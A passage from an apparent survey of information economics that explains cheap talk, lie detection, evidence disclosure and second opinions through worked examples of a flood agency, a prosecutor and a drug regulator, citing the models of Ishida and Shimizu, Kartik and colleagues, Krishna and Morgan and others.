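A decision-maker may be able to create this kind of ignorance deliberately. In *Cheap talk with private signal structures*, Ivanov and Sam let her secretly choose how the expert's signal relates to the truth. If she chooses at random between two perfectly informative arrangements, the expert sees the signal but only she knows which arrangement produced it. She can then get him to reveal everything, whatever his bias.

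### Experts who want to seem honest

The notebooks could also discourage the agency from lying. Suppose they correctly show whether the river is high or low 80 percent of the time, and the agency wants its report to match them. A true report will match 80 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent, so lying reduces the agency's expected payoff by 60 percent of the value it places on a match. If the notebooks were right only 55 percent of the time, lying would reduce the payoff by only 10 percent of that value.

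*Informal communication* (Olszewski, 2004) studies an expert who cares about being perceived as honest and faces a decision-maker with private information. If the expert cares enough, he reveals what he knows in the only equilibrium. This result is stronger than most in cheap talk, where babbling is usually an equilibrium too.

To get this result, the decision-maker may have to ask about things that don't matter for her decision. The minister might ask how high the river rose last winter, which she already knows from the notebooks. But Olszewski finds that such questions may give the expert a reason to lie if his concern for honesty is weaker. An agency that cares mainly about its budget might exaggerate last winter's flood to strengthen its case for a large barrier.

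### A source that is either exact or worthless

The decision-maker's information can discipline the expert even if he does not care about his reputation. Ishida and Shimizu (2012), in *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?*, change only how the decision-maker's source can be wrong. Her signal equals the truth with probability q and is otherwise a random number, and she cannot tell which. The expert's message then has what they call a "dual role", because she learns from it about both the truth and how far to trust her own source.

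In the flood example, imagine that the minister has a single notebook that either gives exactly the right budget or is full of random figures. If its figure falls outside the interval the agency reports, she concludes that the notebook is worthless and spends the midpoint of the interval. If it falls inside, she moves from the midpoint towards the notebook's figure, giving that figure a weight of

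q / (q + (1 − q)L)

where L is the length of the interval as a share of the whole range. A shorter interval earns the notebook more trust, because a random figure is less likely to fall inside it by chance.

Suppose the agency's bias is 10 million and the minister's notebook is equally likely to be exact or worthless. Without the notebook, the agency reports only whether the figure is under or over 30 million, and the minister spends 15 or 65 million accordingly. Now suppose the true figure is 30 million, so the agency wants 40 million, and the notebook is exact. If the agency honestly says "under 30", the two sources agree and the minister spends about 26.5 million, which is much closer to what the agency wants than 15 million. If it says "over 30", she dismisses the notebook and still spends 65 million. The notebook has therefore made honesty more attractive to the agency while leaving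 exaggeration as risky as before.

A notebook with a random figure also discourages exaggeration, though less directly. The figure is more likely to fall inside the longer upper interval, where it makes the budget less predictable, which the agency dislikes.

The agency now strictly prefers to be honest at 30 million, so the boundary can rise. From the formulas in Ishida and Shimizu, it can go as high as about 36 million, which divides the range more evenly and makes the advice more useful:

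| What the minister can use | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Her notebook, with no advice | 25.0 million |
| Advice, with no notebook | 17.6 million |
| Her notebook and the original advice | 14.7 million |
| Her notebook and the improved advice | 13.2 million |

At a bias of 25 million, an uninformed minister gets no useful advice, but the agency can give her some if there is any chance that her notebook is exact. Notebooks with symmetric errors had the opposite effect near that bias. If such a notebook reads slightly less than 30 million and the agency says "over 30", the minister can believe both, so she lowers her budget. She can't compromise this way with a notebook that is either exact or worthless.

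The improvement is not guaranteed, because the original boundary at 30 million is still an equilibrium. A more accurate source also does not always lead to better advice. In examples with biases of 22.5 and 25 million, Ishida and Shimizu find that the best two-interval advice gets worse as the source becomes almost certain to be exact. Random figures are then too rare to discourage exaggeration. They argue that this matters little in practice, since a decision-maker with such a good source has little need for advice.

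The results hold even if her source never produces pure noise, as long as there is some chance that its signal is only weakly related to the truth. The same economists return to sources of uncertain quality in *Cheap talk when the receiver has uncertain information sources* (2019).

### When a weak signal changes everything

So far in this section, the expert's preferences have depended at least partly on what she knows. Arieli and colleagues study an expert who wants the same actions whatever the truth is, like the one who got 4 if the policymaker adopted policy 1, 3 if he adopted policy 0 and 1 if he did nothing. By talk alone, she could average 3. When policy 0 was right, she still recommended policy 1 two times in three, so her recommendation left him exactly 60 percent sure that policy 1 was right, just enough for him to adopt it.

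Now suppose the policymaker has a private source that is right with probability q. In the equilibrium that Arieli and colleagues describe, the expert falsely recommends policy 1 less often, so that her recommendation leaves him exactly 60 percent sure that policy 1 is right even when his source disagrees. If the source is right 60 percent of the time, she recommends policy 1 in 44 percent of the cases where policy 0 is right, compared with 67 percent when he has no source.

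She also does better. When policy 0 is right, she gets 3 on average from either recommendation. When policy 1 is right, his source usually supports her recommendation of it, and she gets about 3.33. Her overall average is

4 − 1/(2q)

which is about 3.17 for this source and approaches 3.5 as the source becomes perfect. An expert who could commit, like the prosecutor, would never gain in this way.

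In their second example, the policymaker can also choose a policy that gives the expert nothing, and he prefers it if he is at least 80 percent sure that the facts favour policy 0. If he has no private source, the expert can still average 3 by recommending policy 0 in a way that leaves him between 60 and 80 percent sure. But she can no longer average 3 if he has a very weak private source that is equally accurate in both cases, such as one that is right 51 percent of the time.

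To leave the decision-maker in doubt after either recommendation, the expert must sometimes recommend each policy when it is right and sometimes when it is wrong. She will do that only if, whichever policy is right, both recommendations give her the same payoff. A recommendation of policy 0 that leaves him between 60 and 80 percent sure always gives her a payoff of 3. A recommendation of policy 1 leaves him so close to adopting it that even a weak source of information can sway him either way. That source sways him towards policy 1 more often when policy 1 is right, so the recommendation's payoff cannot be exactly 3 in both cases.

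She can restore the balance by leaving him near an edge after both recommendations:

| | His source favours policy 0 | His source favours policy 1 |
|---|---|---|
| She recommends policy 0 | He is exactly 80 percent sure, and chooses the policy she dislikes two times in three. She averages 1. | He adopts policy 0. She gets 3. |
| She recommends policy 1 | He does nothing. She gets 1. | He is exactly 60 percent sure, and adopts policy 1 two times in three. She averages 3. |

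Her payoff now depends only on what his source says, so she has no reason to prefer either recommendation. If the source is equally accurate in both cases, she averages 2. If it favoured policy 0 almost every time, she would average close to 1, her payoff from saying nothing.

Arieli and colleagues prove that an expert can keep her best cheap-talk payoff under every very weak private signal only if she could get it without saying anything, or if one of her messages in the best equilibrium leaves the policymaker with no doubt. In the first example, she recommends policy 0 only when it is right, so that recommendation makes him certain and no weak signal can change his mind. She uses both messages only when policy 0 is right, so they need to give her the same expected payoff only in that case. In the second example, certainty would lead him to the policy she dislikes, so she has to leave some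 doubt after both messages.

The test applies when there are two possible truths and the expert's preferences don't depend on which is correct. It shows that predictions about cheap talk can be wrong if the decision-maker has even a little information of his own. Under Bayesian persuasion, by contrast, a very weak private signal leaves the expert only slightly worse off.

### Catching lies

A decision-maker who knows nothing about the river might still sometimes recognize that a statement is false. Balbuzanov's *Lies and Consequences* (2019) shows that even a small chance of detecting a lie can make complete honesty possible in cheap talk. The calculations below apply this idea to the flood agency and the prosecutor.

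Suppose the minister detects any false statement with probability p. The true figure is 40 million, but the agency has a bias of 10 million, so it wants 50 million and considers claiming that amount. If the minister responds to a detected lie by spending either nothing or 100 million, the agency ends up 50 million from its ideal. With squared losses, its expected loss from lying is 2,500p, compared with 100 from telling the truth. A detection rate slightly over 4 percent is enough to deter this lie, and claims closer to either end of the range are easier to deter.

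This depends on how the minister interprets a lie. If she concludes that the agency has only added its usual 10 million, she will spend 40 million, which is what it would have got by being honest. The agency then loses nothing by lying, even when she detects it, so it will always try. The honest equilibrium requires her to draw a much more extreme conclusion from a lie, even though nobody lies in that equilibrium.

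Very reliable lie detection can also undermine truthful advice, because no response to a detected lie then deters every agency. Suppose the agency claims 10 million and the decision-maker detects a lie. If she then spends nothing, an agency whose true figure is zero has nothing to lose by making the claim. If she spends 100 million, an agency whose true figure is 90 million gets exactly what it wants by being caught. Its only risk is that she believes the claim, which is too unlikely to deter it if she detects 99 percent of lies. Spending an amount in between, such as 50 million, tempts an agency whose true figure is 40 million in the same way.

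Dziuda and Salas, in *Communication with Detectable Deceit* (2018), consider an expert who always wants to make the best possible impression, much like the prosecutor without commitment. The judge acquits if he admits that a defendant is innocent or if she detects a lie, so he loses nothing by calling everyone guilty. If she detects 80 percent of lies, she acquits 56 of the 70 innocent defendants and convicts the other 14 along with the 30 guilty ones. She gets 86 verdicts right instead of 70, although the prosecutor is no more honest.

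If the prosecutor can commit, he may respond to lie detection by lying more. Ederer and Min study this case in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (2022). Without detection, he calls 30 of the 70 innocent defendants guilty. If the judge detects 40 percent of lies, he can call 50 of the 70 guilty. She catches 20 of these lies, and the 30 she misses leave her as uncertain as before. Convictions stay at 60 and correct verdicts at 70. She benefits only if she can detect more than four-sevenths of his lies, because at four-sevenths he already calls all 70 innocent defendants guilty and cannot lie more.

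Detection also works only on statements that are clearly true or false, not on vague ones such as an agency's claim that the flood risk is "serious."

The effect of a decision-maker's own information on cheap talk therefore depends on details that are easy to overlook:

| Condition | Effect on advice | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Her information turns reports into gambles that experts rank differently | Helps | Seidmann |
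| Each party has half the answer, and the expert can't predict hers | Helps | Watson |
| The expert cares strongly about seeming honest, and she can check him | Helps | Olszewski |
| Her source is either exact or worthless, and she can't tell which | Can help | Ishida and Shimizu (2012) |
| She sometimes detects lies and responds with an action the expert dislikes | Can help | Balbuzanov |
| A detected lie leaves the expert no worse off than the truth | No more honest | Dziuda and Salas |
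| Her source measures the same thing as the expert's, with symmetric errors | Usually harms | Moreno de Barreda |
| She has two options and a source almost as accurate as the expert's | Can end it | Ishida and Shimizu (2009) |
| The expert's best strategy leaves doubt after every message | Even a weak signal disrupts it | Arieli and colleagues |

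## Experts who can withhold or falsify evidence

Under cheap talk, an expert can lie without penalty unless the decision-maker catches him. Many experts instead hold evidence she can verify, such as crash reports or trial results, and have to spend money or take risks to publish, hide or forge it. Her own information can make such an expert more or less forthcoming, depending largely on which of these actions is expensive or risky for him.

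### How people expect evidence to change other minds

Suppose two engineers, Anne and Bob, disagree about whether a dam is sound. Anne thinks the probability is 20 percent and Bob thinks it is 50 percent. They agree that a certain test is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the dam is sound. A favourable result would raise Bob's belief to 80 percent, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 20 percent. Bob thinks the two results equally likely, so on average he expects to stay at 50 percent. Anne thinks a favourable result has a probability of only 0.32, so she expects Bob's belief to average

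0.32 × 80 + 0.68 × 20 ≈ 39 percent

She therefore expects the test to move him towards her view. Bob expects it to raise her belief from 20 to 28 percent.

| Accuracy of the test | Where Anne expects Bob to end up | Where Bob expects Anne to end up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 39% | 28% |
| 90% | 31% | 36% |
| 100% | 20% | 50% |

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove that this pattern is general if there are two possible truths and both people agree on how reliable the evidence is. They call the result "information validates the prior". If Anne starts with a lower belief than Bob, then

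Anne's belief ≤ her forecast of Bob's belief after a better test ≤ her forecast after a worse test ≤ Bob's belief

where "better" means more informative in Blackwell's sense.

The proof uses the fact that any test result multiplies both people's odds by the same number. Bob's odds start at four times Anne's, so they stay at four times hers. If Anne's belief after the test is a, Bob's is therefore 4a/(1 + 3a), which is a concave function of a. A better test spreads Anne's possible beliefs more widely around the same average. Because the function is concave, this wider spread lowers the average she expects for Bob's belief.

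The theorem holds on average, so a single result can still move two people's beliefs further apart. If the test were right 70 percent of the time, a favourable result would leave Bob at 70 percent and Anne at 37 percent, slightly further apart than before. With more than two possible truths, the theorem requires further conditions on the two people's beliefs and on the evidence.

### When silence or disclosure has a cost

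Even if an expert and a decision-maker start with the same belief, they disagree once the expert hides evidence. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a company has a safety study of its medicine. The study's finding is a probability that the medicine is safe, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The company can show the study to the regulator or claim not to have one. It gains 1 million pounds for each percentage point of the regulator's confidence that the medicine is safe.

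The company publishes findings above some threshold and hides the rest. If neither choice costs anything, the threshold is about 41 percent, which is also what the regulator believes when she hears nothing. Now give her a test of her own that is right 80 percent of the time, with errors independent of the study's:

| Cost to the company | Publishes findings above, if she has no test | Publishes findings above, if she has a test |
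|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 41% |
| Hiding a study costs 10 million | 32% | 27% |
| Publishing a study costs 10 million | 52% | 58% |

In the first row, a company whose finding is exactly at the threshold holds the same belief the regulator would hold if it stayed silent, so it doesn't expect her test to shift her belief in either direction. Kartik and colleagues show that without costs, outside information never changes what the expert discloses, so the regulator gains the full value of her test.

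If hiding a study is costly, the company hides it only if silence would leave the regulator too confident that the medicine is safe. At the old threshold, the company believes the medicine is 32 percent likely to be safe, while the regulator believes 42 percent after hearing nothing, and this 10-point difference is just enough to justify the 10 million cost of hiding the study. But the company expects the regulator's own test to lower her belief to about 38 percent, so hiding the study is no longer worth the cost and the company publishes more.

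In January 2015, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration fined Honda 70 million dollars for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Kartik and colleagues cite the fine as an example of a concealment cost. The theory implies that a carmaker that expects such penalties will report more when the agency has good crash data of its own. The data could also help the agency notice missing reports, which would raise the expected penalty.

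If publishing is costly, the company stays silent about some findings that are better than the regulator thinks. At the old threshold of 52 percent, silence again leaves her estimate at 42 percent, but the company now expects her test to raise it to about 45 percent. Because it expects the test to partly persuade her, the company publishes less.

### When her own test leaves the regulator worse off

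The regulator can lose more from the company's silence than she gains from the test. Suppose the company always has a study, which is right 80 percent of the time, and publishing it costs 55 million. If the company publishes only favourable studies, the regulator's belief is 80 percent when she sees one and 20 percent when she doesn't. Publishing a favourable study therefore earns the company 60 million, which is more than the 55 million it costs.

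Then she acquires a test that is right 70 percent of the time. A company with a favourable study now expects silence to leave her at about 27 percent instead of 20. Publishing earns only 53 million, so it stops. Her average squared error shows what she loses:

| What the regulator can use | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 |
| Her own test | 0.21 |
| The company's study | 0.16 |
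| Both | 0.14 |

The regulator with a test ends up at 0.21, compared with 0.16 for a regulator without one in the best equilibrium. Without a test, there is also an equilibrium in which the company never publishes. The regulator with a test could avoid the loss by paying part of the company's publication costs, which would be better than giving up her test.

*Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Mass, 2024) cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that companies gave more informative earnings guidance when fewer bank analysts covered them. This fits the case where disclosure is costly, although the companies may have had other reasons to improve their guidance.

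A second expert can have the same effects as the regulator's test. Kartik and colleagues find that when publishing is costly, adding an expert can leave the decision-maker worse off, even if the two experts want opposite outcomes. Lowering the cost of publishing helps her when there is only one expert but can hurt her when there are two.

The calculations assume that the sources err independently, but two experts might hold the same study. When disclosure is free and the experts want the same outcome, each discloses more than he would alone, because silence from both looks especially suspicious. When disclosure is free but they want opposite outcomes, each discloses less than he would alone, because the decision-maker may think the other is hiding the study.

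The effects of costs also depend on the expert valuing each point of the decision-maker's confidence equally. They can reverse if he cares much more about very low confidence than about high confidence. For instance, if his payoff is −1/β, where β is her belief, better outside information makes him hide more when hiding is costly and publish more when publishing is costly.

### Forged evidence

Better outside information also makes falsifying evidence less profitable. Suppose a company's evidence puts the probability of safety at 30 percent, but the company can alter the data to raise the regulator's estimate to 60 percent. If she has no other information, this earns the company 30 million. If she has a test that is right 80 percent of the time, the company expects her estimate to fall to about 49 percent on average, which reduces its expected gain to 19 million. If the test is right 95 percent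 of the time, the expected gain is 6 million.

In the model that Kartik and colleagues study, most falsification does not mislead the regulator. Companies with weaker evidence exaggerate by predictable amounts, so she can infer the truth. They still have to exaggerate, because she would assume an honest report was exaggerated too and underestimate the medicine. Only the companies with the strongest evidence are hard to tell apart, because they all make the highest possible claim. When the regulator has better outside information, every company spends less on falsification and fewer of them make that claim, so both sides gain. This result also requires that the company value each additional point of her confidence equally. If it instead valued each equal increase in her odds equally, better outside information would increase the spending.

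The minister's notebooks had the opposite effect on the flood agency, which feared getting a much larger budget than it wanted. The medicine company always wants the regulator to be more confident, so any correction only reduces its gain.

### Designing a test that the expert can see

A decision-maker who chooses her own test has to consider how it will affect what the expert discloses. Lichtig and Mass study this problem when disclosure costs nothing and the test can have only a few results. For example, a bank's strength might be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the bank has proof of it half the time. Its supervisor can run a pass-fail test before rating the bank. She wants the rating to match the bank's strength, while the bank wants the highest rating possible.

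If the bank decides what to disclose before she chooses her test, her best test is a fixed pass mark, which is 41 in this example. She rates a silent bank 66 if it passes and 17 if it fails. A bank of strength 50 knows it will pass, so it hides its proof and gets 66.

If the supervisor can commit to a test in advance, she does better by making the pass mark uncertain. Suppose a bank with a strength of 50 passes only two times in three. If the two ratings stayed the same, the bank would get slightly less than 50 on average by staying silent, so it would show its proof. The ratings change with the test, but Lichtig and Mass prove that the best test still has an uncertain pass mark. Very weak banks always fail, strong ones always pass, and in between the chance of passing rises steadily with strength. The supervisor learns less about banks that have no proof, but more of the banks that have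 proof disclose it.

Lichtig and Mass suggest that bank stress tests involve this kind of uncertainty, since the US Federal Reserve keeps its models confidential. They also find that a supervisor with a test can benefit from also committing to ratings. She would reward some banks for disclosing their strength by rating them above it, and she would rate silent banks below what she believes their strength to be. In standard disclosure models where the decision-maker has no information of her own, this commitment does not help her.

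### When the expert chooses what to find out

An expert may also respond to disclosure rules by gathering less evidence. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds that an expert who has to pay for evidence gathers none if he can certify it for free. He would certify whatever he found, so the decision-maker's belief would not change on average, and he would gain nothing from paying for the evidence.

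Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, considers an expert who can learn for free and in secret, but can prove only certain kinds of findings. If the prosecutor could prove any finding, he would win 60 convictions in 100 cases, as he did by committing to an investigation. The judge does best if certain guilt is the only finding the prosecutor can prove. Weaker claims then don't persuade her, so he finds out the truth in every case and she gets all 100 verdicts right.

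Regulators often ask companies for further studies after approving a medicine, but Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, notes that companies often fail to carry out these studies or to release all the findings. Critics argue that regulators lack the power to enforce such requests, so a company may face little penalty for hiding results. One proposed remedy is a public registry where companies must record every trial and report its outcome. Herresthal shows that this can backfire, because a company may run fewer studies if it can't keep the results private.

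A simplified version of her model involves 100 medicines already on sale, of which 80 are safe and 20 are dangerous. A further study would prove 60 of them safe and 10 dangerous. It would be inconclusive for the other 30, of which 20 are safe. The regulator keeps a medicine on sale only if she is at least 75 percent sure that it is safe. The company agrees that dangerous medicines should go, but it has a lower standard:

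| Company's standard | On sale if results are public | On sale if results are private |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent sure | 80 safe, 20 dangerous | 80 safe, 10 dangerous |
| 60 percent sure | 60 safe, 0 dangerous | 80 safe, 10 dangerous |

If the results are public, the regulator will withdraw the 30 inconclusive medicines as well as the 10 proven dangerous. A company with a standard of 25 percent doesn't think removing 20 dangerous medicines justifies losing 20 safe ones, so it doesn't run the study. If it can keep the results private, it runs the study and reports only the 10 it proved dangerous. The regulator keeps the other 90 on sale because 89 percent of them are safe, and both sides are better off than with a registry.

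A company with a standard of 60 percent will run the study even if the results are public. The regulator then prefers a registry, because she considers withdrawing a dangerous medicine three times as important as keeping a safe one. Herresthal therefore predicts that registries help when companies and regulators have similar standards and do harm when their standards are far apart.

Partial transparency can be even better. In the example, the regulator could inspect one in five private studies, chosen at random, and the company with the 25 percent standard would still be willing to run them. If she inspected more, the company would stop running them.

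The argument for private testing holds only if the company reports evidence that convinces it the medicine is dangerous. Herresthal mentions that GlaxoSmithKline was accused of withholding data that linked its antidepressant Paxil to suicidal behaviour in teenagers, and that a Cochrane review concluded that Roche had withheld trial data to make its influenza drug Tamiflu look more effective. If a company wants to keep its medicine on sale whether or not it is safe, private testing gives the regulator no advantage over a registry.

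## What a second opinion is worth

A minister who distrusts the flood agency can ask another adviser instead of investigating for herself. She will learn less from him if he tends to make the same mistakes as the agency, even if both are trying to help her. If they have interests of their own, they may also change their advice when they learn that she is consulting both.

### Advisers who make the same mistakes

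Suppose five unbiased advisers each estimate the right budget with a typical error of 20 million pounds. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the average of the five estimates has a typical error of about 9 million. But advisers who trained at the same schools and read the same reports will often be wrong in the same direction.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent advisers would be worth as much as a group whose errors are correlated. If every adviser is equally accurate and each pair's errors have the same correlation ρ, the squared error of the average of n estimates is, on average,

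(one adviser's average squared error) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

With m independent advisers, the last factor would be 1/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation of errors | Two advisers are worth | Five are worth | Any number are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.6, five advisers reduce the minister's typical error only from 20 million to 16.5 million, and a thousand would reduce it only to about 15.5 million. She might do better with a less accurate adviser from outside the group. If she averages the agency's estimate with that of a colleague whose errors correlate with it at 0.6, her typical error is 17.9 million. If she instead averages it with the estimate of an outsider whose typical error is 25 million but whose errors are independent,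 her typical error falls to 16 million.

Human experts often agree closely. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies it cites found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

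These figures can't be used directly in the formula, because they measure how closely the forecasts agree, while the formula needs how closely their errors agree. Two perfect forecasters, for example, would always agree but make no errors. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared experts' forecasts with what happened and found only modest dependence between experts in how close their central estimates came to the truth. He also found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

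### When a biased adviser speaks against his bias

An adviser's bias can make his recommendation more useful. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), Calvert explains why a rational decision-maker who receives imperfect advice might prefer an adviser who shares her leanings.

For example, say the minister is 80 percent sure that a barrier is worth building, and will build it if she is at least 50 percent sure. A neutral adviser recommends against 70 percent of bad barriers but also against 30 percent of good ones. If he recommends against this one, she is still 63 percent sure that it is worth building, so she builds it whatever he recommends.

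Another adviser is so keen on barriers that he says no only if the evidence against one is overwhelming. He rejects 20 percent of bad barriers and 3 percent of good ones. When he says no, her confidence that the barrier is good falls to about 38 percent, and she cancels it. With his advice, she gets between 81 and 82 out of 100 decisions right instead of 80. An adviser who dislikes barriers would be no use to her, because she would expect his no and discount it, and she would build even without his yes.

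The keen adviser's advantage is small, and it depends on each adviser giving only a yes or no. A neutral adviser who could set out all his evidence would be more useful than either adviser limited to a one-word answer, but busy leaders often get only a recommendation. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from a biased adviser is especially valuable to leaders who must answer for their mistakes.

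### Two advisers with the same bias

The keen adviser reported his opinion honestly, but if advisers choose their words strategically, a second one with the same bias may add nothing. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) study two experts who both know exactly which action is right and who speak in turn, the second after hearing the first.

Suppose the agency wants 2.5 million pounds more than the right figure and a construction firm wants about 11 million more. If the minister consults only the agency, it can credibly tell her which of four intervals contains the right figure, with boundaries at 10, 30 and 60 million. Her typical error is about 9 million. If she consults both, then in an equilibrium that Krishna and Morgan describe for experts with these biases, the boundaries are at about 0.6, 12 and 34 million. The top interval covers two-thirds of the range, and her typical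 error rises to about 16 million.

The decision-maker can still get the agency's original advice by ignoring the firm, but she cannot do better than that. Krishna and Morgan prove that when two experts are biased in the same direction, also consulting the more biased one never helps. Even the more biased expert would agree beforehand that she should listen only to the other. She would gain from consulting both if neither knew about the other.

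However, the value of a second opinion depends on the order and form of the conversation. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that a second expert can help even if he is as biased as the first or more so, and that the decision-maker prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones. In that model, she has to choose between the experts' proposals and may benefit from committing to an "element of surprise" in how she chooses.

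### Two advisers with opposite biases

In Krishna and Morgan's model, a second expert is much more useful if he wants to pull the decision in the opposite direction from the first. Suppose the agency wants 10 million pounds more than the right figure and the treasury wants 10 million less. The minister asks the agency for a figure, and the treasury can either accept it or name one at least 20 million lower. She spends whatever the treasury accepts or names.

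If the right figure is 50 million, the agency would like her to spend 60 million and the treasury would like her to spend 40 million. If the agency claims 60, the treasury will name 40, and the agency will end up further from its goal than if it had told the truth. If the agency says 50, the treasury can accept that or name 30 or less. It gains nothing by objecting, because 30 is as far from the 40 it wants as 50 is. The agency therefore tells the truth, and the treasury accepts it.

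This doesn't work when the right figure is below 20 million, because the treasury would have to name a figure below zero. In that case, the agency says only "under 20", and the minister spends 10 million. Her typical error is still less than 3 million, compared with about 18 million when she relies on the agency alone. Although the treasury never objects, she needs to keep consulting it because the agency would otherwise go back to exaggerating.

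Krishna and Morgan show that consulting two experts with opposite biases helps unless both are too extreme to reveal anything or an extreme one speaks last. With one round of advice, the decision-maker cannot learn the full truth in every case. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), shows that this may become possible in a longer debate, where the first expert can answer the second.

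*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that even advisers with very large biases can reveal everything if the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose the minister has to set separate budgets for walls and pumps. The agency wants too much spent on walls but agrees with her about pumps, while a pump manufacturer wants too much spent on pumps but agrees with her about walls. She can ask the agency about pumps and the manufacturer about walls, and neither has any reason to lie.

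The method also works if both advisers are biased about both budgets, provided their biases don't point in the same direction. An agency that wants an extra 10 million for walls and 5 million for pumps gains nothing by taking 1 million from walls for every 2 million it adds to pumps. The minister can design her questions so that the agency's report moves the budgets only in that proportion, and the manufacturer's report moves them only in a proportion from which the manufacturer gains nothing.

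These results assume that both advisers know the truth exactly. If they disagree, the minister knows that at least one is lying. Real advisers may disagree because one has made an honest mistake, so she can't punish every disagreement.

### Why a second adviser can make the first less honest

*Interested Experts and Policy Advice* (Austen-Smith, 1993) finds that advisers with imperfect information may each reveal less if the decision-maker consults another. A simple case shows why. The agency's survey of the river reads either "high" or "low", and the larger the right budget, the more likely a "high" reading. If the right budget is 70 million pounds, for instance, the survey reads "high" 70 percent of the time.

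If the minister consults only the agency and believes it, she spends 33 million when it reports a low reading and 67 million when it reports a high one. An agency with a low reading can add 33 million to the budget by lying, but it will lie only if it wants at least half that increase. It therefore tells the truth if its bias is below about 17 million.

Now add a second adviser with a similar survey of his own. If both are honest, she spends 25, 50 or 75 million depending on how many readings are high, so a lie by the agency raises the budget by only 25 million. A smaller increase is less likely to overshoot what the agency wants, and it now tells the truth only if its bias is below 12.5 million. In general, n advisers with the same bias will all be honest only if that bias is no more than

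100 / (2(n + 2)) million pounds

With ten advisers, the limit is about 4 million.

An agency with a bias of 15 million would be honest if it were the minister's only adviser, but not if she also listens to an honest second adviser. If both advisers have that bias, she can get an honest report from one only by ignoring the other, so her typical error stays at about 24 million instead of falling to 20 million. The second adviser makes the agency less honest for the same reason the notebooks did, which is that another source reduces the effect of any exaggeration on her estimate.

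Sah and Loewenstein found a similar effect in four experiments, reported in *Conflicted advice and second opinions* (2015). Advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew that a second opinion was available. The bias increased when they knew the second opinion was poor, and decreased when they knew it was good and easy to get. So a patient who could consult another doctor, but would find it difficult, may get more biased advice from the first doctor without the benefits of a second opinion.

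An adviser may also become less careful because a second opinion can hide his mistakes. *When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2010) describes a government that asks an expert whether to start a reform. Some experts know whether the reform will succeed and others are only partly informed, but all of them want to seem competent. Everyone finds out whether the expert was right if the government starts the reform and persists with it, but nobody finds out if it leaves things as they are.

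After starting the reform, the government gets news about how it is going. The news is always bad if the reform would fail, and sometimes bad even if it would succeed. A poorly informed expert knows that if he wrongly recommends the reform, the government will cancel it before it fails. Suppose half of all reforms would succeed, and the news is good for 80 percent of those. Of every 100 reforms, the government cancels the 50 that would have failed and 10 that would have succeeded, so an expert whose reform is cancelled can still claim that it would have succeeded.

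Liu and Sanyal find that poorly informed experts recommend a reform more often if the government can get news and reverse the reform. The government can be worse off than with no news, particularly if those experts know very little and the news is accurate enough to act on but far from perfect. It might do better to commit to ignoring the news, even though the news would help once the reform had begun.

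### When she does not know whose side an adviser is on

The minister may not know how her advisers are biased, or whether they are at all. In *Fake Experts*, Lahr and Winkelmann (2019) study a group in which some advisers share the decision-maker's aims, others are partisans who want a particular outcome whatever the facts, and the decision-maker can't tell which are which. Lahr and Winkelmann cite an investigation in *Science* that found that most of 107 scientists who advised the US Food and Drug Administration on 28 drugs had received payments from the drugs' makers or from competing firms.

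Suppose the barrier is equally likely to be a good or a bad idea. Eight in ten advisers are honest. The other two are partisans, one who always supports the barrier and one who always opposes it. One time in ten, an honest adviser finds evidence that makes him 99 percent sure whether the barrier is a good idea. The rest of the time he is only 60 percent sure. Partisans claim to be 99 percent sure because that gives them the most influence.

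When an adviser says he is 99 percent sure that the barrier is a good idea, Bayes' rule implies that the minister should be only 64 percent sure. Because partisans also claim to be 99 percent sure, an honest adviser's decisive evidence persuades the minister little more than a hunch would. If three in ten advisers were partisans, a claim of 99 percent certainty would persuade the minister less than a claim of 60 percent. Partisans would then prefer to sound moderate, and in equilibrium every claim in favour would be equally persuasive.

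Lahr and Winkelmann prove that when there are enough partisans, the best form of communication is voting, with a fixed number of votes needed to approve. With fewer partisans, the minister should cap how much any single adviser can influence her but otherwise take stated confidence at face value. Uncertainty about loyalty is most damaging when advisers are specialists, because she loses the benefit of listening most to whoever knows the answer.

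### Persuaders who compete

The cheap-talk advisers could say anything. Competition is more reliable when advisers design investigations and have to report the results, as the prosecutor did. Gentzkow and Kamenica study several such advisers in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017).

The prosecutor's best investigation incriminated 60 of every 100 defendants, of whom 30 were guilty, and the judge convicted all 60. If a defence lawyer who wants as many acquittals as possible can then order further tests, she needs only to prove that one of these 60 people is guilty. That leaves 59 defendants, 29 of them guilty, so the judge is 49 percent sure of each one's guilt and acquits them all.

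The prosecutor has to respond with stronger evidence, but the lawyer can use the same method to undermine the case against any group that contains both guilty and innocent people. If the judge would acquit a mixed group, the prosecutor can clear enough of the innocent defendants that the judge convicts the rest. Only full disclosure leaves neither side with a reason to order another test, so the judge gets all 100 verdicts right. If the second persuader were another prosecutor, the original investigation would still be an equilibrium.

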